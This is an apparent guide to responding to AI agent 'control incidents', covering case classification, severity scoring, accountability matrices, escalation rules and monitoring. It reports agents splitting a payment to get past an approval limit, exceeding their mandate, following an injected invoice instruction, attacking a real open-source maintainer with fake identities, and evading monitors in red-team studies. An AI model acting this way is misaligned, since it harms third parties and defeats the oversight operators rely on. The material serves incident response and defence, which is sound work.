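The manager types "clean up the supplier list". The agent merges the duplicates and then deletes 340 suppliers that the company hasn't paid for two years, including some whose records it must keep for tax purposes. This is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Deleting dormant entries is one normal meaning of "clean up". If a new employee could have made the same mistake in good faith, the fault lies mostly in the instruction, and calling it a control incident seems wrong. If the agent's instructions included a rule against deleting tax records, it would be a control incident. The case is less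 clear if the only rule was a general retention policy that nobody wrote with the agent in mind. The October guidance recommends that operators give agents a clear scope and restrictions, which would also make cases like this easier to judge.

Next, the agent receives an invoice with hidden instructions to email the supplier list to an outside address, and it follows them. An adversary directed the action, so this is a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. If the agent then also deletes the record of the email, it weakens oversight without anyone having directed it to. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the *primary* cause of a control incident, so the deletion could be recorded as a second incident within the first.

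In the third case, the agent notices that the bank details on some old invoices differ from those in the supplier records, and changes 60 records to match the invoices. Many of the old accounts have since closed. The agent's permissions allow these edits, but its mandate covers only addresses. It has therefore broken an implicit limit, which makes this a control incident. It is very likely a cybersecurity incident too, because the payment records are now wrong. If the agent had instead made a mistake while correcting an address, that might also have caused real harm, but it would have been only a malfunction because correcting addresses is within its mandate.

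Finally, an invoice for $18,000 falls due while the manager is on holiday. The agent pays it in two halves of $9,000, each below the approval limit. The company owed the money, and the supplier and total are correct. This is still the clearest control incident of the four, because the agent got round a limit meant to put a person in charge of large payments. No information was at risk, so it is a cybersecurity incident only if the company's security or acceptable use policies cover payments.

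### Responding before the cause is known

These answers were easy to give because the description of each case included its cause. Responders would see only that 60 suppliers' bank details had changed, and after the stolen password they would reasonably suspect a fraudster. They have to start responding before they can investigate whether an action was uninstructed.

Two speakers at the May workshop described how hard it can be to find the cause of an AI incident. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, lists working out causes from a system's observable behaviour among the main obstacles to understanding AI incidents. Brennen (2026), of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong. Brennen recommends that every AI system have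 a short-term containment plan before deployment, stating what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated.

Past incidents are little help in guessing the cause of a new one. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. More recently, the share of intentionally caused incidents has risen in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies incidents from a public database. Neither finding is specific to agents, and both depend on which incidents were reported.

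An operator can use a single type of incident response, triggered by what an agent did rather than why. The response starts when an agent has done something significant outside its mandate or has bypassed a control, and responders initially record the cause as "unknown". They remove the agent's access, stop any jobs it started and save the logs, which they would do whatever the cause. Later they record the cause as an adversary, the operator's own instruction, the agent acting uninstructed, an ordinary software fault, or some combination.

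The alternative is a separate playbook for each cause, which is roughly how published playbooks work. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, released an incident response framework with playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, tampering with an agent's memory and abuse of cloud credentials. These are useful once a team knows it faces an attack. A team that had to choose one in the first hour would be guessing, and none covers an incident that an agent causes without an attacker.

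Starting from effects has drawbacks, because some early response steps depend on the cause. If an attacker planted an instruction in an invoice, other agents may have read the same invoice, and the attacker may have other ways in. If the agent acted without being instructed to, any other agent running the same model on similar work might do the same. Until responders know the cause, they have to check for both possibilities, which takes people and time.

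A low threshold could also produce too many incidents. Chapman (2026), in *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround*, describes companies where staff declare incidents to get attention for a neglected problem or to get round a freeze on software changes. As more declared incidents turn out not to be emergencies, people respond less urgently to the real ones. Chapman is writing about people who misuse the process, but a low threshold set in good faith could have the same result. Ranking events by severity mostly avoids this, since a blocked attempt can wait until the next working day.

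Some duties to notify authorities may also depend on the cause, so lawyers may worry that opening an incident commits the company to a position. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident response from incident reporting. The Forum, an association of AI developers, describes response as containment in real time, and reporting as a formal notice to an authority within a set period afterwards. It wants precise definitions for reporting and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. The Forum has an interest in lenient deadlines, but the separation is sound because a company can respond to an event before it knows how to classify it.

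On balance, effects are the better trigger for most operators. Operators still need the October definition afterwards, because the repair depends on the cause. For an injected instruction, the operator has to change how the agent handles outside text. For the split payment, the operator needs to set a limit on total payments to the same supplier and decide whether this agent should make payments at all.

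### Severity scales

The October guidance asks operators to set up severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, but it doesn't supply a scale and lists severity scores as an area for future work. It names two factors that affect severity: the actions the agent took and the impact on internal or external systems. It adds that some of its practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, so operators need their own scale in the meantime.

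Most software companies already have a severity scale, usually running from sev-0 for a total outage down to sev-4 or sev-5. An engineer's blog post, *AI incident severity taxonomy* (2026), argues that these levels suit software that either works or doesn't, where staff can trace a failure to one change and undo it. The split payment, for example, would not register on an outage scale, because every system in the company was running normally.

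Researchers who keep databases of AI incidents rate harm directly. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on several types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to property. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification*, which describes the method, does not claim that the same score means equal harm in different categories, so nobody should add up scores from different categories. These scales work well for comparing past incidents but are less useful to responders, who need to know how much worse an incident could get.

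The LessWrong post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes a framework for governments, with a five-level harm scale and a list of exceptions that skip it. If a developer has lost control of a model, or somebody has taken a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), escalation starts at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. The stated reason is that there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole risk. An accounts department won't need those triggers, but it can also list events to escalate before it has confirmed any harm.

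Failure-First, a small research project on robots and other physical systems, scores incidents on a 20-point index that has five dimensions and takes autonomy into account. The highest score, 17, went to a drone attack, partly because the drone was fully autonomous. Warehouse injuries to workers whose pace a robot sets scored 15 despite much lower autonomy, because they happened on such a large scale. The scores rest on the project's own judgement of 38 incidents, so they are weak evidence that the weighting is right.

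For an incident involving an agent, five things seem to matter most beyond the loss so far.

- **Autonomy** matters because it affects how much the operator doesn't know. The Coalition for Secure AI describes four levels. At the lowest are assistants that it calls perceptively autonomous. Next are agents that observe independently but act under human direction, then agents that work independently but ask for approval of critical decisions, and finally agents with no human supervision. Responders should score the level at which the agent actually worked. The accounts agent was supposed to ask for approval of large payments, and it didn't.
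- **Reversibility** decides how much of the harm will be left after a good response. Staff can restore a deleted record from a backup, but nobody can unsend an email.
- **Speed** decides how long people have. OpenAI's agents went from reading a store of secrets to full control of a server in about 75 minutes.
- **Reach** covers how many systems, people and organisations the action touched. Once it includes outsiders, the operator can no longer repair everything by itself and may not even be able to see the damage.
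- **Continuing access** means that the agent, a sub-agent or a scheduled job can still act. A small incident with live credentials behind it can be more urgent than a large one that is over.

### Scoring the bank details and the split payment

A simple matrix gives each factor 0, 1 or 2 points. Suppose staff discover the changed bank details two hours before the weekly payment run, and a clerk receives a daily list of the agent's changes. Also suppose staff discover the split payment the day after the agent made it, with another large invoice due later that week, and nobody reviews the agent's small payments.

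| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Bank details | Split payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approved the action | A person routinely checks soon afterwards | Nobody was going to check | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it fully | Undoing it needs outside help | Some of it is permanent | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | The harm has stopped growing | It could grow within days | It could grow within hours | 2 | 1 |
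| Reach | One internal system | Several internal systems or one outside party | Several outside parties | 0 | 1 |
| Continuing access | Removed and checked | The agent's normal access | Access that the operator didn't grant or can't list | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 6 |

The split payment scores higher, but the bank details need attention first. If nobody acts before six o'clock, the company will try to pay up to 60 suppliers through the wrong accounts. The scores for reversibility and reach would then both rise to 2, the score for speed would fall to 1 because the next run is a week away, and the total would be 7. A total that mixes present and future harm can hide such a deadline. The simplest fix is to require immediate containment for any score of 2 on speed or continuing access, whatever the total, much as the framework for governments skips its own harm scale.

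Six points is defensible even though the company owed the invoice, because the agent has shown that it will get round an approval limit, and the next large invoice might be fake. But the matrix doesn't include the size of the loss, so a payment of $18 million would get the same score. Operators should record the loss separately, on whatever scale they already use for money and outages. The points are arbitrary, and a hospital or a power company would want a factor for physical danger. Scores go out of date quickly, so responders should redo them when something changes, for example when they have cut the agent off and checked that the cutoff worked.

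### What the May workshop found

More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, where a recurring question was whether existing guidance was sufficient. Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, argued in an abstract that every phase of the older SP 800-61 cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent (NIST, 2026). Nelson, the lead author of the current revision, was more cautious and asked which example incidents would justify new guidance.

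NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's bulletin, the report covers gaps in preparedness and response. The future work it identifies suggests that the answer was no, or at least not entirely. NIST doesn't propose replacing the existing guidance. Besides updating SP 800-61, it lists possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, along with work on monitoring and evidence, information sharing, and how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users.

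In May, Raunak and Cihon had planned two workstreams, one to update cybersecurity incident response for attacks on AI and the other to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. NIST's agenda shows that the workshop's breakout sessions followed the same division. Control incidents don't fit well into either workstream, because they involve no attack and may do no harm. The split payment would fall outside both. NIST may have noticed this, since its November bulletin describes the second group as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", and the May version did not mention unintended actions.

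The participants also could not discuss the best example, because they met eight weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of them, Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, sat on the panel about responsibility for AI agents.

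## Who is accountable for an agent and who must be called

NIST lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now operators have to decide it themselves. An operator should separately assign four things that people often confuse: who does the response work, who is accountable for it, who has authority to stop the agent, and who is legally liable for the harm.

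After the accounts agent changes 60 suppliers' bank details, an analyst does the response work by tracing the edits and restoring the old details. The security lead is accountable for the response and has to explain to the directors if it goes badly, perhaps without having opened a log. The duty analyst has authority to cut the agent off at two in the morning. Legal liability is separate. If a payment has gone to the wrong account, the company probably still owes the supplier the money, but the analyst and the security lead do not.

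### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table with activities down the side and roles across the top. The common version, RACI, uses four letters. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work. A (accountable) marks the person who makes the final decision and answers for the result, and each row should have only one A. C (consulted) marks people who give a view before the decision, and I (informed) marks people who hear about it afterwards.

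The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes a sample matrix for organisations to adapt. Its four roles are an incident commander who directs the response, an AI engineer, a legal and compliance role, and a communications role. The commander is accountable for declaring an incident, taking the model offline and producing the final report, but the engineer carries out all three tasks. The engineer also carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it.

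When the system is an agent, the matrix has no role for whoever requested it or decided what it may do, or for the company that supplies the model. The commander has to consult legal staff before taking a model offline, which could delay an emergency stop. The engineer who decides what went wrong may also have built the system.

The version below has a named business owner, a security lead, a model supplier and a legal lead.

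| Activity | Business owner | Security lead | Model supplier | Legal lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mandate and permissions | A, R | C | – | C |
| Stop the agent | I | A, R | I | I |
| Declare an incident | I | A, R | I | I |
| Find out what the agent did | C | A, R | C | C |
| Find out why the model did it | I | A | R | C |
| Tell outsiders | R | C | I | A |
| Let the agent resume | R | A | C | C |
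| Review the incident | C | C | C | A, R |

The business owner has to be a named person, not a department, so that responders know whom to call. For the accounts agent, it would be the finance manager. Nobody is marked C (consulted) in the row for stopping the agent, so the security lead, or the duty analyst acting for the security lead, can stop it without waiting for anyone's opinion. The supplier does some of the work but is never accountable, because the operator can't overrule the supplier's staff and can only hold the supplier to its contract.

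The last two rows are more debatable. The business owner makes the case for letting the agent resume, but the security lead decides, because the owner loses time and money while the agent is off. The legal lead runs the review mainly because the other three were more closely involved. Lawyers aren't neutral either, since they may prefer a report that admits little, so a company with internal auditors should probably have them run the review instead. In a small company, one person may fill several columns, but somebody else should at least run the review.

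### Developer, operator and user

CoSAI divides responsibility between providers and consumers of AI. It makes providers, including the developers of the underlying models, responsible for the model's robustness, its alignment (how reliably it acts as intended), standard guardrails and the security of the servers it runs on. Consumers, including the organisations that use the model, handle prompts, filtering within their application, compliance monitoring and detecting incidents.

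This is a reasonable starting point for agents. The operator chose the agent's mandate, permissions and monitoring, so it should answer for them and expect the first call when something goes wrong. The developer should answer for how the model behaves when an operator gives it sensible instructions. A user usually answers only for the request. In CoSAI's example, a rogue agent closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks", and nobody would blame that person. The manager who typed "clean up the supplier list" bears more of the blame, because the instruction was vague and the agent could delete tax records.

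The operator can't inspect the model's training, and the developer can't see what the operator's permissions allow. A contract has to address both problems in advance, and four points matter most.

- **Access to logs.** The contract should state which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over. It should also settle whether the operator gets the model's full reasoning, because commercial services often show only a summary.
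- **Contact points.** Each side needs a number that reaches security staff at a weekend. Calls may come from the supplier as well. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two organisations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its models had not noticed them.
- **Response times.** The supplier may answer the phone in ten minutes and take a week to send the logs, so the contract needs separate limits for answering, stopping the agent and supplying evidence.
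- **Power to suspend.** The operator should be able to have the supplier end any sessions still running on the supplier's machines. The contract should also say whether the supplier may cut an agent off on its own authority, and how much warning it must give.

An operator's contracts with its own customers should also let it suspend, without penalty, any service that depends on an agent. A small business buying a model on standard terms won't get most of these protections, but it can still keep its own record of every tool the agent uses and choose a supplier partly by whether anyone answers the emergency number.

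### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, had an incident in July 2026 while operating models that other organisations had developed. It was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to retrieve protected data from them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

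AISI set the task, ran the agents in its own research environment and deliberately gave them internet access. It also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists AISI as the deployer. The agents did not break out of the test environment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic contrasts this with three incidents it had reported on 30 July, in which its own models got online because of a mistake in a third party's test environment. Accountability is harder to assign in these cases because one company developed the models and another built the environment. Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, told Axios that it was running its own investigation.

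AISI had the transcripts of its test, but no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team running the evaluation started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

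For the longer investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that AISI had the models' full reasoning but lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. AISI, the operator, could therefore see what the agent did but could only guess why training by Anthropic, the developer, had produced that behaviour.

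AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It wrote in August that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders. Some of its prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such a prompt. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

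Anthropic's first statement was more general. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company saying the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. By October, the company was examining its own model's role in the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

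AISI's October experiments help divide the blame, because they tested whether clearer information would have stopped the model. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, changing the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it continues a long task. They made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25.

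A plain prohibition would therefore probably have prevented most of these attacks, and AISI made a mistake by leaving it out. The experiment may understate the effect of a prohibition, since operators normally put such limits in the prompt. But an operator shouldn't have to forbid attacks on strangers, and Anthropic is accountable for a model that sometimes carries them out despite an explicit instruction. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often stated that the attack would harm a real person, so missing information doesn't fully explain the problem.

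### Escalation and authority to stop

AISI's hour compares well with the five and a half hours OpenAI took to begin stopping its runs on 19 July. Interrupting a test causes little disruption, but a company whose agents serve customers may find the decision to stop them harder, which is a reason to make it beforehand.

An escalation rule needs a trigger, a time limit and somebody to call next. The table gives example rules for the accounts agent. A hospital would want shorter limits, and a company without night staff would need an outside provider to meet the limits in the table.

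| Trigger | First action | Who must know, and when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control blocked the agent and it stopped trying | Duty analyst records a near-miss | Business owner, next working day | Security lead takes over the following day |
| The agent acted outside its mandate or got round a control | Duty analyst suspends the agent | Security lead and business owner, within 30 minutes | Call their deputies after 15 minutes |
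| Harm could grow within hours, or nobody can list the agent's access | Duty analyst suspends the agent and calls for help with connected systems | Security lead at once, finance director within an hour | Call deputies after 5 minutes; the analyst may then hold the next payment run |
| The incident reaches outsiders, or the stop fails | Security lead takes command | Chief executive and legal lead within an hour, board chair the same day | Call their deputies after 15 minutes |

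The triggers all describe what happened, whatever the cause, and the company can use them alongside its severity levels. The time limit should start at the alert, because a limit that starts when somebody confirms the incident leaves people unlimited time to confirm it. OpenAI's new time limits for severe alerts work similarly.

Each person in the table needs a deputy with the same authority and system access, so that the deputy can use the controls without waking someone else. The finance director normally decides whether to hold the payment run, but the analyst also has permission to hold it because the payments would otherwise go out if the director and the deputy were both asleep.

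The duty analyst should be able to suspend any agent without asking permission, just as the analyst could lock the clerk's account. Clerks who work with the agent should also have a simple way to suspend it, or a number to call to have it suspended. Far fewer people should be able to turn the agent back on, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while a mistaken suspension usually delays a few invoices.

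Staff will only use this authority if a false alarm doesn't count against them. An analyst who gets a complaint from the sales director after one unnecessary stop will probably phone several people before the next one. The business owner can reduce such mistakes by listing the tasks that nobody should interrupt halfway and whom to call about each. For a few agents, such as one that balances the load on an electricity network, an immediate stop could be worse than the incident, so the operator needs a tested way to hand the work to people first.

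An executive may have to close a service, approve emergency spending or speak in public. The board should be told the same day if the agent has harmed outsiders or staff can't stop it, and later if executives want to restart the agent while its behaviour remains unexplained. AISI advises organisations to make cyber security a board-level responsibility, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face incident. Analysts still shouldn't have to wait for a director before stopping an agent.

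### When the team running an agent judges its conduct

The people who run an agent know how it normally behaves, so it was sensible for AISI's evaluation team to do the first review. But the people who run an agent shouldn't make the final judgement, because they chose the agent and its permissions, and a serious finding may end their project. They may also need the agent back to meet a deadline, which is reason enough to favour an innocent explanation.

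Developers and operators have a similar problem when they investigate the same incident. Both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may be the reason, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Anthropic would benefit from the first explanation, and AISI would benefit if discussion centred on the model rather than on the environment AISI had built.

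Some evidence supports AISI's doubts. In a larger set of simulated tasks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Better training may still have made a difference, but an operator should ask how the supplier tested a new version before accepting the claim that it "no longer does this".

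Anthropic's search for other incidents is a good argument for outside review, because preparing records for an outside reviewer led it to an incident it had missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found a set the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

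How much a review can find depends on its terms. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its staff to share confidential information. These terms are considerably broader than those OpenAI agreed with its outside investigators. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review of the July test.

Outside reviewers still depend on the companies they review. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the model, the first time it had done so with any of its models. AISI had access by the time of its October study, but a developer can delay findings by delaying access. Reviewers may also use tools made by the companies they review. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's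 Opus 5 to classify the behaviour of every model they tested, including Opus 5 itself.

Few operators could arrange or would need a review on this scale. For most incidents, a manager from another department or the company's auditor is enough, if the reviewer can read the original logs and talk to staff without their manager present. An outside specialist is worth the cost when an agent has harmed other organisations or interfered with the records that the company would use to investigate it. The company should write down these conditions beforehand, because those deciding after an incident may be the people under review.

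### Japan's chief AI officers and the US liability draft

Some organisations have a chief AI officer, an executive responsible for AI across the organisation. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a confirmation flow for this officer. The institute organises its guidance around how well people can observe what an AI system is doing and how well they can contain it, which gives four possible situations. If staff can switch off the accounts agent but can't see what it changed, they have what the institute calls limited observation, and may have to shut down far more than necessary. If they can see every change but can't intervene, they have limited control. The institute regards a system that people can neither observe nor control as the most dangerous.

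Those two questions would also make a good test for approving an agent. A chief AI officer could refuse to let an agent start work until its business owner had shown that staff could see its actions and stop it. The officer could also approve restarts after serious incidents. The RACI matrix has no equivalent role because it covers one agent at a time, but a company with 50 agents needs somebody to notice that 12 of them share a credential.

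Emergency stops should not require any such approval. The institute expects staff to detect many AI incidents as ordinary cybersecurity incidents and recognise the AI's role only later, so the security team will often be responding before anyone thinks of calling the chief AI officer. The institute also envisages an AI system that assesses an incident's causes and extent. This might save time in the first hour, but a named person would still have to be accountable for acting on the assessment.

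None of these arrangements determines who pays for the harm. The Record reported in August that the incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about liability, and legislators have only begun to answer them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

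If a rule like that had applied to the AISI test, a claim for any harm by Mythos 5 would have gone to Anthropic, even though AISI had opened the internet connection and written the faulty prompts. A good argument for such a rule is that only the developer can change how the model behaves for every operator, and it is more likely to do so if it pays for the failures. But the developer doesn't choose an agent's permissions, and an operator that never pays has less reason to keep them narrow. Liability would also depend largely on whose intention counts, since an operator can ask for an action that the developer didn't intend.

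If the developer could recover part of the cost from a careless operator, both would have a reason to take care. They can already agree to this in their contract, but the contract can't limit the rights of an open-source maintainer or a supplier harmed by the agent, because neither signed it.

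## Noticing and reconstructing what an agent did

The duty analyst can suspend the accounts agent only if something draws attention to it. When the agent changes 60 suppliers' bank details, it uses the credential the company gave it, from the company's own server, during its normal hours. Failed logins, unusual locations, known malicious software and network scanning trigger alerts designed for intruders, but the agent's changes involve none of these.

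*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a chatbot that an attacker has persuaded to reveal another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other successful request. The paper recommends combining three kinds of detection: rules that match known attack phrases, classifiers that judge the intent behind prompts and outputs, and checks for unusual behaviour. The rules don't help when nobody attacked, and a classifier looking for malicious intent may miss an agent that is only trying to finish its task. Detecting control incidents therefore depends mostly on the checks for unusual behaviour.

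### What to watch

Tool calls are the best place to start, because a model can't change anything outside its own text without one. The operator needs to see the details of each call as well as the name of the tool. The accounts agent routinely updates supplier records, so the tool's name alone wouldn't show that it had made an unusual change, such as replacing a supplier's account number.

Software can check every call the agent makes against much of its mandate. It should raise an alert when the accounts agent changes a bank account number, or when its payments to one supplier within about a week add up to more than the approval limit. Such rules should produce few false alarms because they flag things the agent has no reason to do, but they miss anything the operator didn't think of.

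Operators can catch some of the rest by watching for unusual volume. An agent that edits 15 records on a normal day and deletes 340 in ten minutes should be investigated, whatever its instructions were. But high volume can be legitimate, since the workload may triple at the end of the month. A new version of the model can also abruptly change how an agent behaves, so the operator has to measure normal behaviour again after each update.

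New communication channels are easier to overlook. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a service meant for software packages, and an accounts agent could do the same in the comments field of a supplier record. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. An alert when an agent first writes to a new place would help enforce this limit.

NSA lists three forms a control incident can take: unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, and breaking into systems. A security team would look for all of these in network and server logs. The split payment would probably not stand out in either, so a company whose agents handle money also needs its ordinary financial checks.

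Operators will learn of some incidents only when an outsider complains. The October guidance asks them to create channels for such reports. A supplier whose payment has gone missing will phone the accounts department, where a clerk may treat the call as a billing query, so staff need to know when to ask whether an agent was involved. It also helps if every message an agent sends outside the company names the operator and gives a contact address. Operators cannot rely on outsiders alone, though, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

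### Testing and protecting the monitors

Under the October guidance, operators should test and secure their monitors as well as run them. As part of preparation, they should send any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, where software can inspect it. They should pay particular attention to channels an agent could use to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Johnson reports that the agencies also want independent outside auditors to assess the monitoring.

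Johnson reads the guidance as a caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But the sentence Johnson quotes recommends only that operators have both people and AI systems attack the controls before using them. The broader caution would still be timely. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes it as typical to use one leading AI agent to monitor another.

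A lack of alerts can mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor is broken. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test claims about their monitors. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the developer uses agents internally. OpenAI would have failed that test in July, since it had not turned on its reasoning monitors for the runs that led to the break-in. Another claim is that the monitors would detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and a third is that the monitors are trustworthy. The third may be the hardest to establish, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.

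An agent should not have permission to change its monitor, the monitor's rules or the logs. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A monitor built on a language model is also open to prompt injection, because it reads text that the agent wrote. CoSAI recommends strong security controls for all such monitors.

An ordinary operator can run a basic test with few resources. Once a month, someone uses a test copy of the agent to change a fake supplier's bank details and times how long the alert takes to reach the analyst's phone. The operator also needs an alert for when the logs stop arriving, because an agent that disables its log will not trigger any other warning.

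AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its July test live, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes, including real-time monitoring, that AISI promised to make before resuming those evaluations, and reports that AISI has made all three.

### How much monitors miss

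AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Two studies from late 2026 give some idea of how much monitors miss when an agent tries to evade them.

In *Red-Teaming Auto Mode*, Remedios, Storf and colleagues (2026) tested the blocking monitors in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These monitors check each action before the agent takes it and send refused actions back with a reason. An attacking agent running on Anthropic's Opus 5 tried to complete a side task before the monitor had blocked it 20 times. More than 55% of the attacks got past the monitors.

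This tested the monitors much harder than most operators' agents will. Remedios and colleagues say that most of the dangerous actions agents have taken so far came from over-eagerness, which is what developers designed these monitors to catch. An agent that splits a payment to get its work done may be far easier to catch than one that makes 20 attempts to beat the monitor. The 55% figure is a better guide to what would happen with an agent as persistent as those in July.

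*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI, draws on tests of models before release. In one experiment, models tried to escape simulated test environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), gives results for the most weakly protected environment, where a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named Derwent.

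The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in every environment, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs in this one. The 45% also isn't the monitor's miss rate, because an attempt could fail without the monitor catching it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. This is a good argument for strong containment even where an agent might get through it, because the extra steps give the monitor more to detect.

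Operators also need to know how often a monitor flags harmless work. The rate depends on what their agents do, so the best way to measure it is to trial the monitor on their own traffic and have people check a sample of the alerts.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the company has 50 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, and that ten of these 100,000 actions break a mandate. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions, so analysts receive about 1,000 false alerts a day along with the nine real ones. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 84 hours to check, which is more than ten analysts can do in a working day.

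| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, analysts would soon learn to close alerts without reading them, including the nine that matter. Even 0.01% can be too high for a very large search. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have given people about 48,000 extra transcripts to read.

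The operator can reduce the alert load without a better monitor. If one task changes 60 bank accounts, grouping alerts by task produces one alert instead of 60. A slower, more careful check can review whatever the first one flagged, although two checks that use the same model will probably make some of the same mistakes. If the monitor blocks the actions it flags, many false alarms only make the agent try again and never reach an analyst. The operator can then reserve phone calls at night for actions that nobody could undo in the morning.

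### The records an investigation needs

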